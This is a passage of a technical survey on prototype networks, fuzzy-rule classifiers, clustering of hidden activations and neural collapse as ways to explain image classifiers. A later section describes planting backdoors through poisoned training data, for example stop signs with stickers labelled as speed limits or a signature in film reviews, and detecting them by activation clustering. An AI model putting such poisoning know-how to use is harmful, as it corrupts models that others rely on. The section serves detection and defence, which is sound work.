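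*This Looks Like That* introduced ProtoPNet, the network whose explanations led people in Kim and colleagues' bird studies to believe many wrong predictions. It classifies a photograph in four steps:

1. Convolutional layers turn the photograph into a grid of activation vectors, one for each region.
2. The network measures the distance $d$ from each vector to each prototype and converts it to a similarity score, $\log\frac{d+1}{d+\epsilon}$, where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. A distance of 1 gives a score of 0.69, and a distance of 0.02 gives 3.9.
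3. For each prototype, the network keeps only the highest score in the grid.
4. The output layer computes each class score as a weighted sum of these similarity scores.

At the end of training, each prototype moves to the nearest vector from a training image of its class, so the network can display the matching patch. Researchers have since built networks of this kind for time series, graphs and image segmentation (Schlinge, 2025). A common complaint is that the prototypes are redundant. Zhu, Fan and colleagues note in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (2025) that they usually repeat the same few concepts.

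### One fuzzy rule per class

Yeganejou's first deep fuzzy classifier clustered the features of an already trained network, which reduced its accuracy. DCNFIS, which Yeganejou and colleagues published in 2023 and revised in 2024, trains the features and the clusters together. It replaces the dense layers at the end of a convolutional network with one fuzzy rule for each class. A rule has the form "if feature 1 is near this value, and feature 2 is near that value, and so on, then the class is coat".

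Let $x_j$ be the value of feature $j$. Rule $i$ has a centre $\mu_{ji}$ and a sharpness $\beta_{ji}$ for each feature, and the log membership of the feature in the rule is

$$M_{ji} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\beta_{ji}\,(x_j - \mu_{ji})^2.$$

This is 0 at the centre and becomes more negative with distance. The strength of the rule is the sum over all features, $\omega_i = \sum_j M_{ji}$. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying the memberships, but avoids products too small for a computer to represent. The class score then adds a weighted sum of the features and a constant:

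$$\zeta_i = \omega_i + \sum_j W_{ji}\,x_j + b_i.$$

Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts the centres, the sharpness values, the weights and the convolutional layers together. ANFIS, the 1990s design that DCNFIS adapts, multiplies the weighted sum by the rule's strength. Yeganejou and colleagues add the two instead, which keeps the training signal from growing out of control.

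Each cell below gives the mean test accuracy in per cent over ten training runs, first for the ordinary network and then for its DCNFIS version. Wide ResNet is a ResNet with fewer but wider layers.

| Data set | LeNet | ResNet | Wide ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.21, 99.23 | 99.57, 99.59 | – |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90.36, 90.10 | 94.64, 94.40 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 73.11, 73.39 | 93.13, 93.02 | 96.62, 96.68 |
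| CIFAR-100 | 43.25, 43.30 | 74.52, no significant difference | 78.50, 77.53 |

Only two of the differences were statistically significant, and both favoured the ordinary network, by 0.11 points for ResNet on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 points for Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100. The fuzzy rules therefore lowered accuracy by at most about one point, whereas Yeganejou had lost nearly seven points on CIFAR-10 by clustering the finished network.

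On ImageNet, DCNFIS ended up more accurate than the ordinary network. Yeganejou and colleagues took Xception, a larger convolutional network, froze its trained features and trained only a new classifier on top. The ordinary classifier reached 75.99% and the fuzzy one 77.62%. When they trained everything from scratch, the ordinary network reached 67.83% after 200 passes through the data and DCNFIS 67.32%. After 400 passes, the ordinary network was still at 67.92%, while DCNFIS had reached 75.18%.

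The comparison puts the ordinary network at a disadvantage, though. Xception normally uses dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the network doesn't memorise its examples. No version of dropout existed for the fuzzy classifier, so Yeganejou and colleagues removed it from both. By the 200th pass, Xception was more than 99% accurate on its training images, a sign that it was memorising them. The researchers acknowledge that Xception's accuracy was higher in its original paper.

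### The linear term

The class score has two parts, and only $\omega_i$ measures closeness to a centre. The weighted sum can therefore change the class that membership alone would select. Suppose the rule for "shirt" has its centre at (0,0), the rule for "coat" has its centre at (4,0), and every $\beta$ is 1. The shirt rule has no linear term, and the coat rule has weights (−3, 0) and a constant of 8. For an image at (1,0), the scores are as follows.

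| | Shirt | Coat |
|---|---|---|
| Rule strength | −0.5 | −4.5 |
| Linear term | 0 | 5 |
| Class score | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability | 0.27 | 0.73 |

The image is three times as far from the coat centre as from the shirt centre, yet the network classifies it as a coat. If membership decided the class, the border would run halfway between the centres, where the first feature equals 2. The class scores instead produce a border through the shirt centre, where the first feature equals 0.

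Completing the square shows what has happened. As long as $\beta_{ji}$ is positive,

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\beta_{ji}(x_j-\mu_{ji})^2 + W_{ji}x_j = -\tfrac{1}{2}\beta_{ji}\Big(x_j-\mu_{ji}-\frac{W_{ji}}{\beta_{ji}}\Big)^2 + \text{constant}.$$

The linear term moves the centre by $W_{ji}/\beta_{ji}$ and adds a constant to the class score. In the example, the score for "coat" is highest at (1,0) rather than at (4,0). A second network with its coat centre at (1,0), no weights and a constant of 0.5 would give the same scores for every input, but in that network the image at (1,0) belongs to the coat rule. Two DCNFIS networks can therefore give identical class scores and still assign images to different clusters, so the class scores don't determine which clustering training will produce.

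The accuracy results don't show how much the rules matter either. If training shrank every $\beta$ to zero, all the rules would have a strength of 0 for every image, and DCNFIS would become an ordinary output layer. An easy check would be to count the test images whose strongest rule belongs to the predicted class, but Yeganejou and colleagues don't report this count. An analyst could also replace each $\mu_{ji}$ with the shifted centre after training. Distances to the shifted centres, plus one constant per class, would then fully explain the decision. But where $\beta_{ji}$ is tiny, the shifted centre could lie far from any real image.

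### Medoids from the rules

Reading a rule would explain little, because it has a condition for every feature the convolutional layers produce and the features have no names. Yeganejou and colleagues instead assign each training image to its strongest rule, so they no longer need a separate clustering step. As in Yeganejou's thesis, they explain each group by its medoid and a saliency map, here made by guided backpropagation.

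The grouping uses only $\omega_i$, so in the example the image at (1,0) would help determine the medoid of "shirt" even though the network classifies it as a coat. The medoids for Fashion-MNIST appear as one representative per class, which suggests that rule strength and class mostly agree on that data set. The saliency maps may also fail to reflect the fuzzy rules, because Sixt and colleagues found guided backpropagation to be insensitive to the weights of later layers, which in DCNFIS include those rules.

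The maps look sensible for some of the clothes. For the medoid of "dress", a long line of pixels from the armpit to the hip counts against the class. For the medoid of "T-shirt/top", the line fades out halfway down, and the area just below the end of each sleeve is strongly negative, so long sleeves would count against a T-shirt.

Yeganejou and colleagues then examined 18 of the roughly 1,140 training images that the network misclassified, including a long-sleeved top that it classified as a pullover. They judged each image's map to be closer to the medoid map of the predicted class than to that of the true class. These 18 images are better evidence than the single barred 7, but they again selected the images themselves and compared the maps by eye, knowing both the predicted and true classes.

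Yeganejou and colleagues also found that the medoid of "T-shirt/top", a T-shirt with sleeves, represents its class badly. They picked out the first 32 sleeveless tops in the class, 31 of which the network had classified correctly. In a two-dimensional projection of the features, all 32 lay together in a separate part of the class, some way from the medoid. The network evidently recognises sleeveless tops, but they can't have their own medoid because each class has only one rule. Yeganejou and colleagues conclude that in such cases the medoid explains only the images near it, and they propose splitting the rules' clusters in future work.

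The maps were most useful for finding a fault in how the data was prepared. DCNFIS was at first less accurate on Fashion-MNIST than the ordinary networks. The medoid maps for sandals, sneakers and ankle boots showed the faint outline of a long-sleeved top that was not in the pictures. The outline came from a routine step that subtracts the average training image from every picture. Half of the ten classes are dresses or clothes for the upper body, so the average image looks like a top. Removing this step raised test accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, more than the variation between repeated runs.

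The published confusion matrices show that mistakes on the training images fell from 1,889 to 1,142. About 90% of that improvement came from tops, pullovers, coats, shirts and dresses, and only 59 of the 747 corrected mistakes involved shoes. The strange outline on the shoes led to the right repair but did little to show where the errors were.

### How much of the decision goes through the clusters

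Later systems differ in how directly the clusters determine the class. Explainable Prototype-based Image Classification (ExPIC) uses only the clusters, giving each image the class of its nearest prototype. The prototypes are whole training images from dense parts of the latent space. Vasconcellos, Tavora and colleagues describe the system in *Explainable prototype-based image classification using adaptive feature extractors in medical images*, which appeared online on 21 November 2025.

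Vasconcellos and colleagues argue that ordinary training gathers each class around a single point, which leaves little variety to choose prototypes from. They start with VGG-16, compress its features by principal component analysis and find a first set of prototypes. Then they retrain the network one layer at a time, from the last to the first, and look for new prototypes after each stage. The retraining minimises what they call the cluster density error:

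$$\text{CDE} = (1-\alpha)\,\text{MSE}(x,y) + \frac{\alpha}{\text{MSE}(x,z)+\epsilon}.$$

MSE is the mean squared difference between two feature vectors, $x$ is the image, $y$ is the nearest prototype of its own class, and $z$ is the nearest prototype of any other class. The first term pulls the image towards $y$ and the second pushes it away from $z$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and an MSE of 1 between $x$ and $y$, the error is 2.5 if the MSE between $x$ and $z$ is 0.25, but 0.625 if it is 4. Because each image moves towards only one prototype of its class, the class can keep several separate clusters.

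The best result across four sets of medical images was 95.01% accuracy with 43 prototypes. Vasconcellos and colleagues report 98.38% fewer prototypes than a competing classifier needed, which implies the competitor had about 2,650. A doctor could look through 43 images in a few minutes. But the clusters are dense because the training rewards density, so they show little about how an ordinary network would arrange the same images.

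The second system, *ProtoGMVAE* (Blanchard, Ducottet and colleagues, 2026), classifies images using cluster probabilities. It uses a variational autoencoder, which resembles the autoencoder in deep embedded clustering, but its encoder maps each image to a small Gaussian distribution, and training keeps these distributions close to an assumed overall distribution. In ProtoGMVAE, the overall distribution is a Gaussian mixture whose centres are the prototypes. For a new image, the network outputs a probability $y_k$ for each prototype, and the score for each class is a weighted sum of these probabilities, with no constant term.

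No prototype belongs to a fixed class, and the most probable prototype does not always determine the predicted class. Suppose an image has probabilities of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 for three prototypes. The first has a weight of 2 for "coat" and the other two have a weight of 2 for "shirt", with all other weights at zero. The scores are 0.9 for "coat" and 1.1 for "shirt", so the prediction is "shirt". A table of the three probabilities and their weights would fully explain this decision, but such a table cannot fully explain a DCNFIS decision as long as the linear term uses the features directly.

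ProtoGMVAE uses a separate branch of the network to predict the probabilities from the image's features, rather than calculating them from distances to the centres. Training only encourages this branch to agree with the mixture, so for an unfamiliar image it might assign a high probability to a prototype whose centre is far away. Comparing the branch's output with probabilities computed directly from the mixture would show how often this happens.

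Blanchard and colleagues compared its accuracy with that of ProtoPNet and ProtoVAE, an earlier variational autoencoder with prototypes. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

| Data set | ProtoPNet | ProtoVAE | ProtoGMVAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.7 | 99.4 | 99.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 85.4 | 91.9 | 91.6 |
| SVHN | 88.6 | 92.2 | 90.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 67.8 | 84.6 | 82.0 |

Each system had 50 prototypes for MNIST and SVHN and 100 for the other two datasets. The number had little effect on accuracy, which stayed between 91.3% and 91.6% on Fashion-MNIST as the number of prototypes rose from 20 to 150. Unlike DCNFIS, ProtoGMVAE can distribute its prototypes unevenly, according to the variety in the data. Trousers all look much alike, so only 6 of the 100 prototypes represented them.

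FXP-Net mixes prototypes with a linear term, like DCNFIS, but with fixed proportions. Pakravan (2026), in *A multi-level fuzzy explainable prototype network for sex classification across brain atlases*, which a journal accepted in June 2026, trained it to tell men from women by brain scans taken at rest. The data came from 1,206 young adults. The network compresses a stretch of brain activity to 32 numbers, $z$, and compares them with 16 prototypes, eight for each sex. The membership in prototype $k$ is

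$$\mu_k = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert z-p_k\rVert^2}{2\sigma_k^2}\right),$$

where $p_k$ is the prototype's position and $\sigma_k$ its reach, both learned in training. As in possibilistic clustering, the memberships don't have to add up to 1. The network adds up the memberships for each sex, with learned weights. The final score is 0.7 times this sum plus 0.3 times the output of an ordinary linear classifier.

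With these proportions, the linear classifier can still outweigh the prototypes, despite their 70% share. Suppose the prototypes give women a score of 0.6 and men 0.3, and the linear classifier gives women 0 and men 1. The totals are 0.42 for women and 0.51 for men, so the model predicts a man even though the prototypes favor a woman. For a scan far from every prototype, the memberships are practically zero and the linear classifier alone determines the prediction, though the low memberships would at least alert a reader who saw them.

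Pakravan distinguishes membership from decision by computing two sets of relevance scores for the brain regions, one for the memberships and one for the difference between the class scores. Parts of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning and self-control, ranked high in both sets with three ways of dividing up the brain. A comparison like this would connect Kauffmann and colleagues' heat maps to a network's answers. But Pakravan averages the absolute scores over many people, so the two sets could agree overall even if the prototypes and the final score point in opposite directions for a particular person.

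Pakravan reports a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for the two sexes) of more than 95% in the best setting. FXP-Net was competitive with an ordinary convolutional network and significantly better in several settings. The figures may be slightly too high, because Pakravan apparently used the same people's data both to decide when to stop training and to measure accuracy.

### Latent similarity and visible similarity

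If the class depends only on distances, an explanation by distances is faithful to the decision, but it may still mislead the reader. A picture of the nearest prototype helps only if the likeness the reader sees is the one the network's distance measures. *This Looks Like That* reports that the patches nearest to a prototype generally show the same thing, such as the heads of black-footed albatrosses. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, showed that patches that look different to people can be close in latent space, and that patches that look alike can be far apart.

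Their first experiment made ProtoPNet match prototypes to parts of a picture that don't look similar to people. They took photographs of birds that the network classified correctly and changed the brightness of some pixels by at most 3%, too little for a person to notice, so that a prototype would match a different part of the picture. In one example, a prototype showing a bird's head matched the head in the original photograph but the stomach in the altered one, with an even higher similarity score. The network still classified the species correctly in the examples they display.

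To measure how often this works, they tried to move each of the five best-matching prototypes in 200 photographs and counted a success if at least one moved. They succeeded for 99.5% of the photographs with one network and 93.0% with another. These results show that a high similarity score doesn't guarantee that a person would see a resemblance. The rates don't measure how often ordinary photographs produce absurd matches, because someone has to design such noise.

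In the second experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues saved the pictures of 100 of the 200 bird species as heavily compressed JPEG files, which leaves faint traces that people hardly notice, and trained ProtoPNet on the mixture. This is closer to everyday conditions, because such a mixture could arise by accident if the pictures of different classes came from different sources. Three networks were 80% to 82% accurate on test pictures with the same compression, but only 45% to 50% accurate on the original pictures. The pictures of the other 100 species were identical in both tests, so if both halves were equally hard, the networks correctly classified only about 10% to 20% of the original pictures of species that they had learned from compressed files.

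The similarity scores fell sharply too, even though the two versions of a picture look the same to a person. The networks had learned to rely on the compression, but their explanations still just showed one patch of a bird beside another. Hoffmann and colleagues worry most about medical images, where fewer people would notice an explanation that makes no sense.

They tried a remedy for each problem. Training on deliberately disturbed images cut the success rate of the first attack from 99.5% to 34.0% on one network, but also lowered accuracy from 75.8% to 56.3%. The remedy for the second problem, compressing random training pictures from every class, worked better. Accuracy on the original pictures was 76% to 78%, about the same as with normal training, and the similarity scores became more stable, though not completely. This remedy requires knowing in advance which irrelevant cue the network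 might learn.

In *PIP-Net*, Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023) accept that prototypes can fail to match human perception and that one prototype may stand for several different things. They add a training rule meant to bring the network's measure of similarity closer to human perception. According to Vasconcellos and colleagues, the network also keeps as few prototypes as it can while still classifying well.

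ProtoGMVAE passes each cluster centre through its decoder and displays the resulting image, so it doesn't need to show the nearest training example instead. On Fashion-MNIST, its sandal prototypes range from flip-flops to high heels, whereas ProtoVAE's look like a blurred average of all sandals. When the only two classes were odd and even digits, ProtoGMVAE's 20 prototypes included every digit, while most of ProtoVAE's were abstract shapes.

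Blanchard and colleagues also measured the mean squared pixel difference between each image and its decoded prototype. ProtoGMVAE had the smallest difference on all four data sets. On Fashion-MNIST, for example, it was 0.0023, compared with 0.0076 for ProtoVAE. The decoded prototypes therefore resemble the images they represent. However, pixel differences only roughly approximate human judgement, since moving a shoe a few pixels to the left can produce a large difference that people would consider unimportant.

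Decoding does not remove the problem with compressed files either. A decoder trained to keep the average pixel error small can leave out faint traces, because they contribute almost nothing to the error. A network could then rely on those traces while its decoded prototypes looked clean. Blanchard and colleagues report no tests with compression or designed noise.

ProtoGMVAE was 2.6 points less accurate than ProtoVAE on CIFAR-10 and 2.2 points less accurate on SVHN. Blanchard and colleagues attribute the gap to how ProtoGMVAE places similar-looking images close together in latent space, which makes them harder to separate when they belong to different classes.

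## Tests with hidden subgroups and planted examples

In most of the studies so far, researchers judged their clusters by looking at them. A group of horses all facing one way is convincing, but without a list of the groups that should appear, researchers couldn't count the ones the clustering missed. In some experiments, researchers know the groups in advance because they withhold some labels from the network or add examples of a known kind to the training data. They then cluster the activations and count how many examples end up in the right group. Stano and colleagues did this when they planted textures in brain scans.

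*Probing clustering in neural network representations* (Nguyen and Kornblith, 2023) gives a medical example of why hidden groups matter. Earlier researchers had run k-means on the activations of a network trained on chest X-rays. Among the patients labelled with pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, they found a large cluster who already had a chest drain. Doctors insert the drain to treat the condition, so a network that only detects drains is useless for diagnosis.

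### Broad labels and withheld finer ones

Nguyen and Kornblith tested when such groups form clusters. They used BREEDS, which arranges part of ImageNet into broad classes, such as "garment" or "bird", that each contain several of the original classes. Their three data sets had 13, 17 and 26 broad classes, with four finer classes in each. The test has four steps:

1. Train a network on the broad labels only.
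2. Pass the validation images through it, record their activations at one layer, and scale each activation vector to length 1.
3. Within each broad class, group the vectors by Ward's method into between 4 and 40 clusters.
4. Compare the clusters with the finer labels, which the network never saw.

Purity is one measure of agreement. Each image gets the finer label that is most common in its cluster, and purity is the share of images for which this label is right. Small clusters inflate purity. ImageNet has 50 validation images per original class, so a broad class here has 200. Dividing these at random into four equal clusters gives a purity of about 0.31, and a random division into 40 clusters of five gives about 0.50.

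The other measure, adjusted mutual information, corrects for this:

$$\text{AMI} = \frac{I - \mathbb{E}[I]}{\tfrac{1}{2}(H_{\text{clusters}} + H_{\text{labels}}) - \mathbb{E}[I]}.$$

Here $H$ is the uncertainty about an image's cluster or label, and $I$ is how much knowing the cluster reduces the uncertainty about the label. $\mathbb{E}[I]$ is the average reduction for random clusters of the same sizes. Random clusters therefore score about 0 and a perfect match scores 1.

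The finer classes separated poorly. A preliminary test on VGG-16 used unscaled activations from the layer before the output. Ward's method reached purities of 0.368, 0.364 and 0.377 on the three data sets, and k-means did about as well. If this test used four clusters per class, these purities are about 0.06 better than chance. In the main experiments, AMI was low but above zero throughout the network.

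Nguyen and Kornblith then shuffled the hierarchy with 13 broad classes, so that each label covered four unrelated kinds of thing. AMI rose substantially across the layers of both VGG-16 and ResNet-50, with the largest gains in the layers near the end. They suggest that a network can recognise all birds by their shared features, but has to learn separate features for four unrelated things. Clustering is therefore best at finding subgroups that look very different from each other, and less good at finding subtle ones, which an analyst is also more likely to overlook.

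The next table shows the percentage accuracy on broad classes and how the finer classes clustered. ViT-B is a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and processes each one using information from all the others.

| Network | Accuracy, natural classes | Accuracy, shuffled classes | Clustering of the finer classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.2 | 88.3 | Best at the end of the network |
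| VGG-16 | 86.3 | 76.5 | Best at the first of the three dense layers |
| VGG-16 with batch normalisation | 86.6 | 78.1 | Same maximum, at an earlier layer |
| ViT-B | 81.3 | 72.6 | Lower maximum than ResNet-50 |

In Nguyen and Kornblith's table, ViT-B is 11 to 16 points less accurate than ResNet-50, so its clusters may be worse simply because the network learned less. Nguyen and Kornblith present the weak clustering as a difference between architectures that perform similarly.

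Batch normalisation rescales each unit's activations during training, using their mean and spread over a batch of examples. It improved clustering in the middle layers of VGG-16 without raising the maximum. Layer normalisation, which rescales the activations of each example separately, helped less. *Impact of Batch Normalization on Convolutional Network Representations* (Potgieter, Mouton and Davel, 2025) also reports better clustering with batch normalisation. Again, the CIFAR-10 networks with better clusters were more accurate, at 86.0% with batch normalisation and 79.4% without it.

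The choice of layer also matters. Nguyen and Kornblith also trained a linear classifier on each layer to predict the finer labels. Its accuracy rose almost steadily with depth, whereas AMI rose and fell, even between neighbouring layers. A layer can therefore contain the information needed to tell two subgroups apart without placing them in separate clusters. Training the network with squared error instead of the usual cross-entropy made little difference in most layers but lowered AMI in the last few.

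The most troubling result for explanations is that networks differing only in their random start mostly grouped the images differently, even though their AMI at each layer was nearly the same. Ward's method involves no randomness, so the differences must come from the networks. Two equally accurate classifiers could therefore give different neighbours as the explanation for the same photograph. Agreement between runs was high only in some layers, notably the last few of the networks trained on shuffled classes, where the clusters also matched the finer labels best. Comparing clusters across several training runs would be a useful check when nobody knows the true groups.

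### Neural collapse

Clusters in the last hidden layer may also do no more than repeat the labels. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 networks of three designs on seven sets of images, and continued long after the networks classified practically every training image correctly. They found four tendencies in the last hidden layer, which together they call neural collapse:

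1. The activations of each class gather at the class mean.
2. The class means become equally long, measured from the overall mean, and spread out at equal angles, as wide as possible. With $C$ classes, the cosine between any two is $-1/(C-1)$, or −0.11 for ten classes.
3. The output weights for each class come to point in the same direction as the class mean.
4. The network's answer approaches the class whose mean is nearest.

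The fourth tendency follows from the second and third if the constants in the output layer don't favour any class. The difference between the squared distances to two centres is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, as in Kauffmann and colleagues' rewriting of k-means. Here the constant is zero when activations are measured from the overall mean, because the class means are all the same distance from it. Since the output weights point along the class means, the class with the nearest mean also has the highest score.

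In a fully collapsed network, distance to the class means would predict the network's answer perfectly, but clustering the training images would only return the classes, so the explanation would amount to "this is a cat because it is in the cat cluster". The distances between the centres would not show which classes are similar, because "cat" would be exactly as far from "dog" as from "truck". *Hypernym Bias* (2025) describes collapse as the last stage of a process in which the network separates broad groups of classes first and finer ones later. An analyst who wants to know which classes the network represents as similar should therefore look at an earlier stage of training or an earlier layer.

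Neural collapse is only partial in real networks. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) describes the process as gradual and starting before training accuracy is perfect, and *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) notes that standard training does not enforce it. In *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model*, Wu and Mondelli (2025) prove for a three-layer network that the spread within classes must be small when the training error and its gradient are small, within a limit that depends on the size of both.

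New images may collapse less than training images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that collapse does not occur on the CIFAR-10 test images for a ResNet-18, although other researchers have found that it carries over to new samples. Such a difference would help explain why Liu and Arık's surrogate matched its network on every training image but on only 92% of new ones.

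### Finer groups after collapse

Even in a collapsed class, the small differences that remain between images can have a clear structure. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five unrelated pairs, such as aeroplanes with dogs and cats with ships. They trained a ResNet-18 on the five labels until it collapsed by the usual measures. The images formed five tight clusters, but within each cluster, images from the same original class were still closer to each other than to images from the other class.

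To measure how much of the original labelling survived, Yang and colleagues compressed the activations of each merged class to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method designed to keep neighbours together, and split them in two with k-means. They then trained a new output layer on the same activations, using the ten resulting groups as labels. It classified more than 93% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, about as many as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. They had to match the groups to the class names afterwards, and they knew in advance that each merged class had two parts, whereas an analyst with real data would not know how many to look for.

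An ordinary table of memberships would not show these groups. Suppose a training image is 0.1 away from the centre of its merged class and 10 away from the other four centres. With a fuzzifier of 2, its membership in its own class is 0.9996, whether it shows an aeroplane or a dog. If the analyst clusters that class separately, an aeroplane image might be 0.02 from the aeroplane centre and 0.2 from the dog centre, which gives memberships of 0.99 and 0.01. The analyst has to cluster within each class to find the finer groups, as Nguyen and Kornblith did.

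The groups were still visible after 1,000 passes through the training data. The reverse experiment split each of the ten original classes at random into two labels, and traces of those classes remained at the end of training. For a network with one hidden layer and data from four Gaussian clouds, Yang and colleagues also proved that two clouds with the same label stay separate in that layer.

However, the separation was weaker when Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the 20 natural coarse classes of CIFAR-100. Bicycles overlapped with motorcycles, and crabs with lobsters, though both kinds of bike stayed apart from buses and trains. Classes merged at random separated much better, as in the BREEDS results. The effect appeared in the last hidden layer of ResNet and DenseNet but not of VGG, and its strength depended on the training settings. Nguyen and Kornblith did find finer clusters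 in VGG-16, but these were clearest in earlier layers.

*Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) maps how the units of each layer are connected in their activity, an idea from brain imaging. Late in training, these maps become more variable within a class, even as the activations themselves gather at the class mean.

These experiments show that the subgroups are present in the latent space, but not that the network uses the difference between them. The output layer may give that difference no weight, as with the grass in the tiger example. In a collapsed class, the points are so close together at the last hidden layer that the difference can hardly matter there, but earlier layers may still have recognised aeroplanes by their wings and dogs by their fur. To find out, a researcher would have to change the activations, for instance by removing the direction that separates the groups at an earlier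 layer, and see whether the network's predictions change.

### Finding tampered training data

Clustering within classes also has a use in security. Someone who can add examples to a training set can give a network a backdoor, so that it works normally until an input carries a certain mark. For example, if the training data include stop signs with a sticker on them, labelled as speed limits, the network may learn to read any stop sign with that sticker as a speed limit. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, search for such examples without needing any data that they already know to be clean:

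1. Train the network on the untrusted data.
2. Record every training example's activations at the last hidden layer, and sort them by class.
3. Compress them to ten dimensions by independent component analysis, which looks for directions that vary independently of one another.
4. Split each class into two clusters with k-means.
5. Decide whether either cluster consists of tampered examples, and inspect it.

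The idea is that the network labels both a genuine speed limit sign and a stop sign with a sticker as speed limits, but for different reasons. For the stop sign, it has to recognise the sign's own features as well as the sticker, and its activations should reflect this.

Chen and colleagues added the tampered examples themselves, so they could score the result. The F1 score in the table is high only if the method finds most of the tampered examples and raises few false alarms.

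| Data | Accuracy (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clustering activations | 99.97 | 99.96 |
| MNIST, clustering pixels | 58.61 | 15.80 |
| MNIST with 7, 8 and 9 merged, tampered with 4s, 5s and 6s | 99.9 | 99.68 |
| Traffic signs, speed limits | 100 | 100 |
| Traffic signs, warning signs with two kinds of tampering | 100 | 100 |
| Film reviews, negative | 100 | 100 |

In the first two rows, 10% of the data was tampered with, so calling every image clean would have been 90% accurate. Clustering the pixels was less accurate than that. With 33% of the data tampered with, its accuracy reached 90.8%, still well below the result for clustering activations.

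K-means always returns two clusters, even for a clean class, so step 5 is essential. Chen and colleagues compared three checks on ten classes, each in a clean and a tampered version. The first is cluster size. Clean classes split roughly between 50/50 and 70/30, so a much smaller cluster is suspicious. The second is the silhouette score, $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, where $a$ is a point's average distance to its own cluster and $b$ is its average distance to the other cluster. Averaged over each class, the score ranged from 0.07 to 0.11 for clean classes and from 0.09 to 0.33 for tampered ones.

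The third check worked best. It trains a new network without the suspicious cluster, then uses it to classify the examples left out. The score is the number of these examples that get their original label divided by the number that get the most common other label. If 2 get the original label and 90 get another, the score is 0.02, and the examples probably belong to that other class. Scores were at most 0.13 for tampered clusters and at least 3.54 for clean ones, so the recommended threshold of 1 separated them all.

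A person can then confirm the finding by looking at the cluster. For the traffic signs, a sheet of thumbnails showed stop signs with notes stuck on them, all labelled as speed limits. For the film reviews, the smaller cluster contained 479 of the 5,277 reviews labelled negative. Its typical words included "good" and "fun", along with the made-up signature that served as the mark.

Chen and colleagues also repaired one of the MNIST networks. They gave the tampered images their correct labels and continued training on those images alone, which took 14 passes, compared with 80 for retraining from scratch. On a mixture of clean and tampered images, the error rate for each digit fell from 31–36% to at most 1.6%. Correcting the labels of the cluster's members changed the network's answers, which goes further than showing that the cluster exists.

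These near-perfect rates are weak evidence that clustering can find natural subgroups. In the merged class of 7s, 8s and 9s, the tampered images were clearly separate, but the three digits were much less well separated from each other. Chen and colleagues point out that the network had to learn to distinguish a 4 from the merged class, but not a 7 from an 8. A planted example with a wrong label is therefore easier to find than an ordinary subgroup. However, *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that separation is not guaranteed for every kind of tampering.

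### Clustering explanations within a class

A subgroup can be present in the activations without affecting the answer, so another approach is to cluster relevance scores, which estimate how much each hidden unit or input contributed to the answer. Dreyer and colleagues found spurious cues by clustering the scores of hidden units. Kage and Andreadis (2021), in *Class Introspection*, used the scores of input pixels instead. They computed the scores with SHAP, a software package that estimates Shapley values, then compressed them from 784 to 5 dimensions and clustered them within each predicted class. For the clustering they used DBSCAN, which joins points that have enough neighbours within a distance $\varepsilon$ and treats isolated points as noise. The analyst has to choose $\varepsilon$ but not the number of clusters.

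To create hidden subgroups, the researchers merged two MNIST digits under one label and trained a small network, which was about 98% accurate. They report that when they merged 1s and 8s, that class split into two clusters and the other classes did not split. Clustering the raw pixels failed to separate 1s from 8s but did separate 0s from 1s. The chart they give as evidence for their method is labelled as the merger of 0 and 1, the pair that clustering the pixels could already separate. They tested all 45 pairs but give no overall success rate, so it's hard to tell how much the explanations help.

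Pixel explanations also partly reproduce the input image. The version of SHAP that Kage and Andreadis used compares each image with a reference, and a pixel that equals the reference contributes nothing. The map for a 1 therefore looks roughly like a 1 and the map for an 8 like an 8, even if the network applies the same rule to both. Kage and Andreadis warn that a badly chosen $\varepsilon$ puts the whole class into one cluster or marks most of it as noise, and that their compression is unsuitable for complex photographs. They also say the method works less well if the network assigns to the merged class whatever fits no other class.

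In *Unpacking “Baby”*, Santos, dos Santos and Murai (2025) connect clusters within a class to the class score more directly. Their method, XICH, starts with k-means on the last features of a ResNet, usually with five clusters per class. It then puts two images from each of two clusters in the same class into a two-by-two mosaic and passes the mosaic through the network. Grad-CAM maps the evidence for the class across the mosaic by weighting each feature map by its effect on the class score, adding the weighted maps and discarding negative totals. A cluster's dominance is its share of this evidence, averaged over 25 mosaics. If the evidence in one mosaic totals 40 and 35 for the first cluster's images and 15 and 10 for the second's, the first cluster's share for that mosaic is 0.75.

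On CIFAR-100, babies seen from the front dominated babies seen from the side, who dominated babies lying further away in a bed. Colourful trains seen from the side dominated dark trains seen from the front. This study had no withheld labels, so names such as "side view" come from looking at the pictures. Santos and colleagues test each difference statistically. But five clusters make ten pairs per class, or 1,000 pairs over 100 classes, and about 50 would pass a 5% test by chance.

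In a ResNet, the class score is a weighted sum of the averaged features, so Grad-CAM at the last layer shows almost exactly what each part of the mosaic adds to the score. An image that gets a high class score on its own should therefore tend to dominate the mosaic. Santos and colleagues found no such correlation and take this as a sign that dominance measures something new. But the correlation could also be missing because the mosaic changes how the network processes each image, or because Grad-CAM discards important negative evidence. In either case, dominance in a mosaic would be a poor guide to how the network classifies each image on its own.

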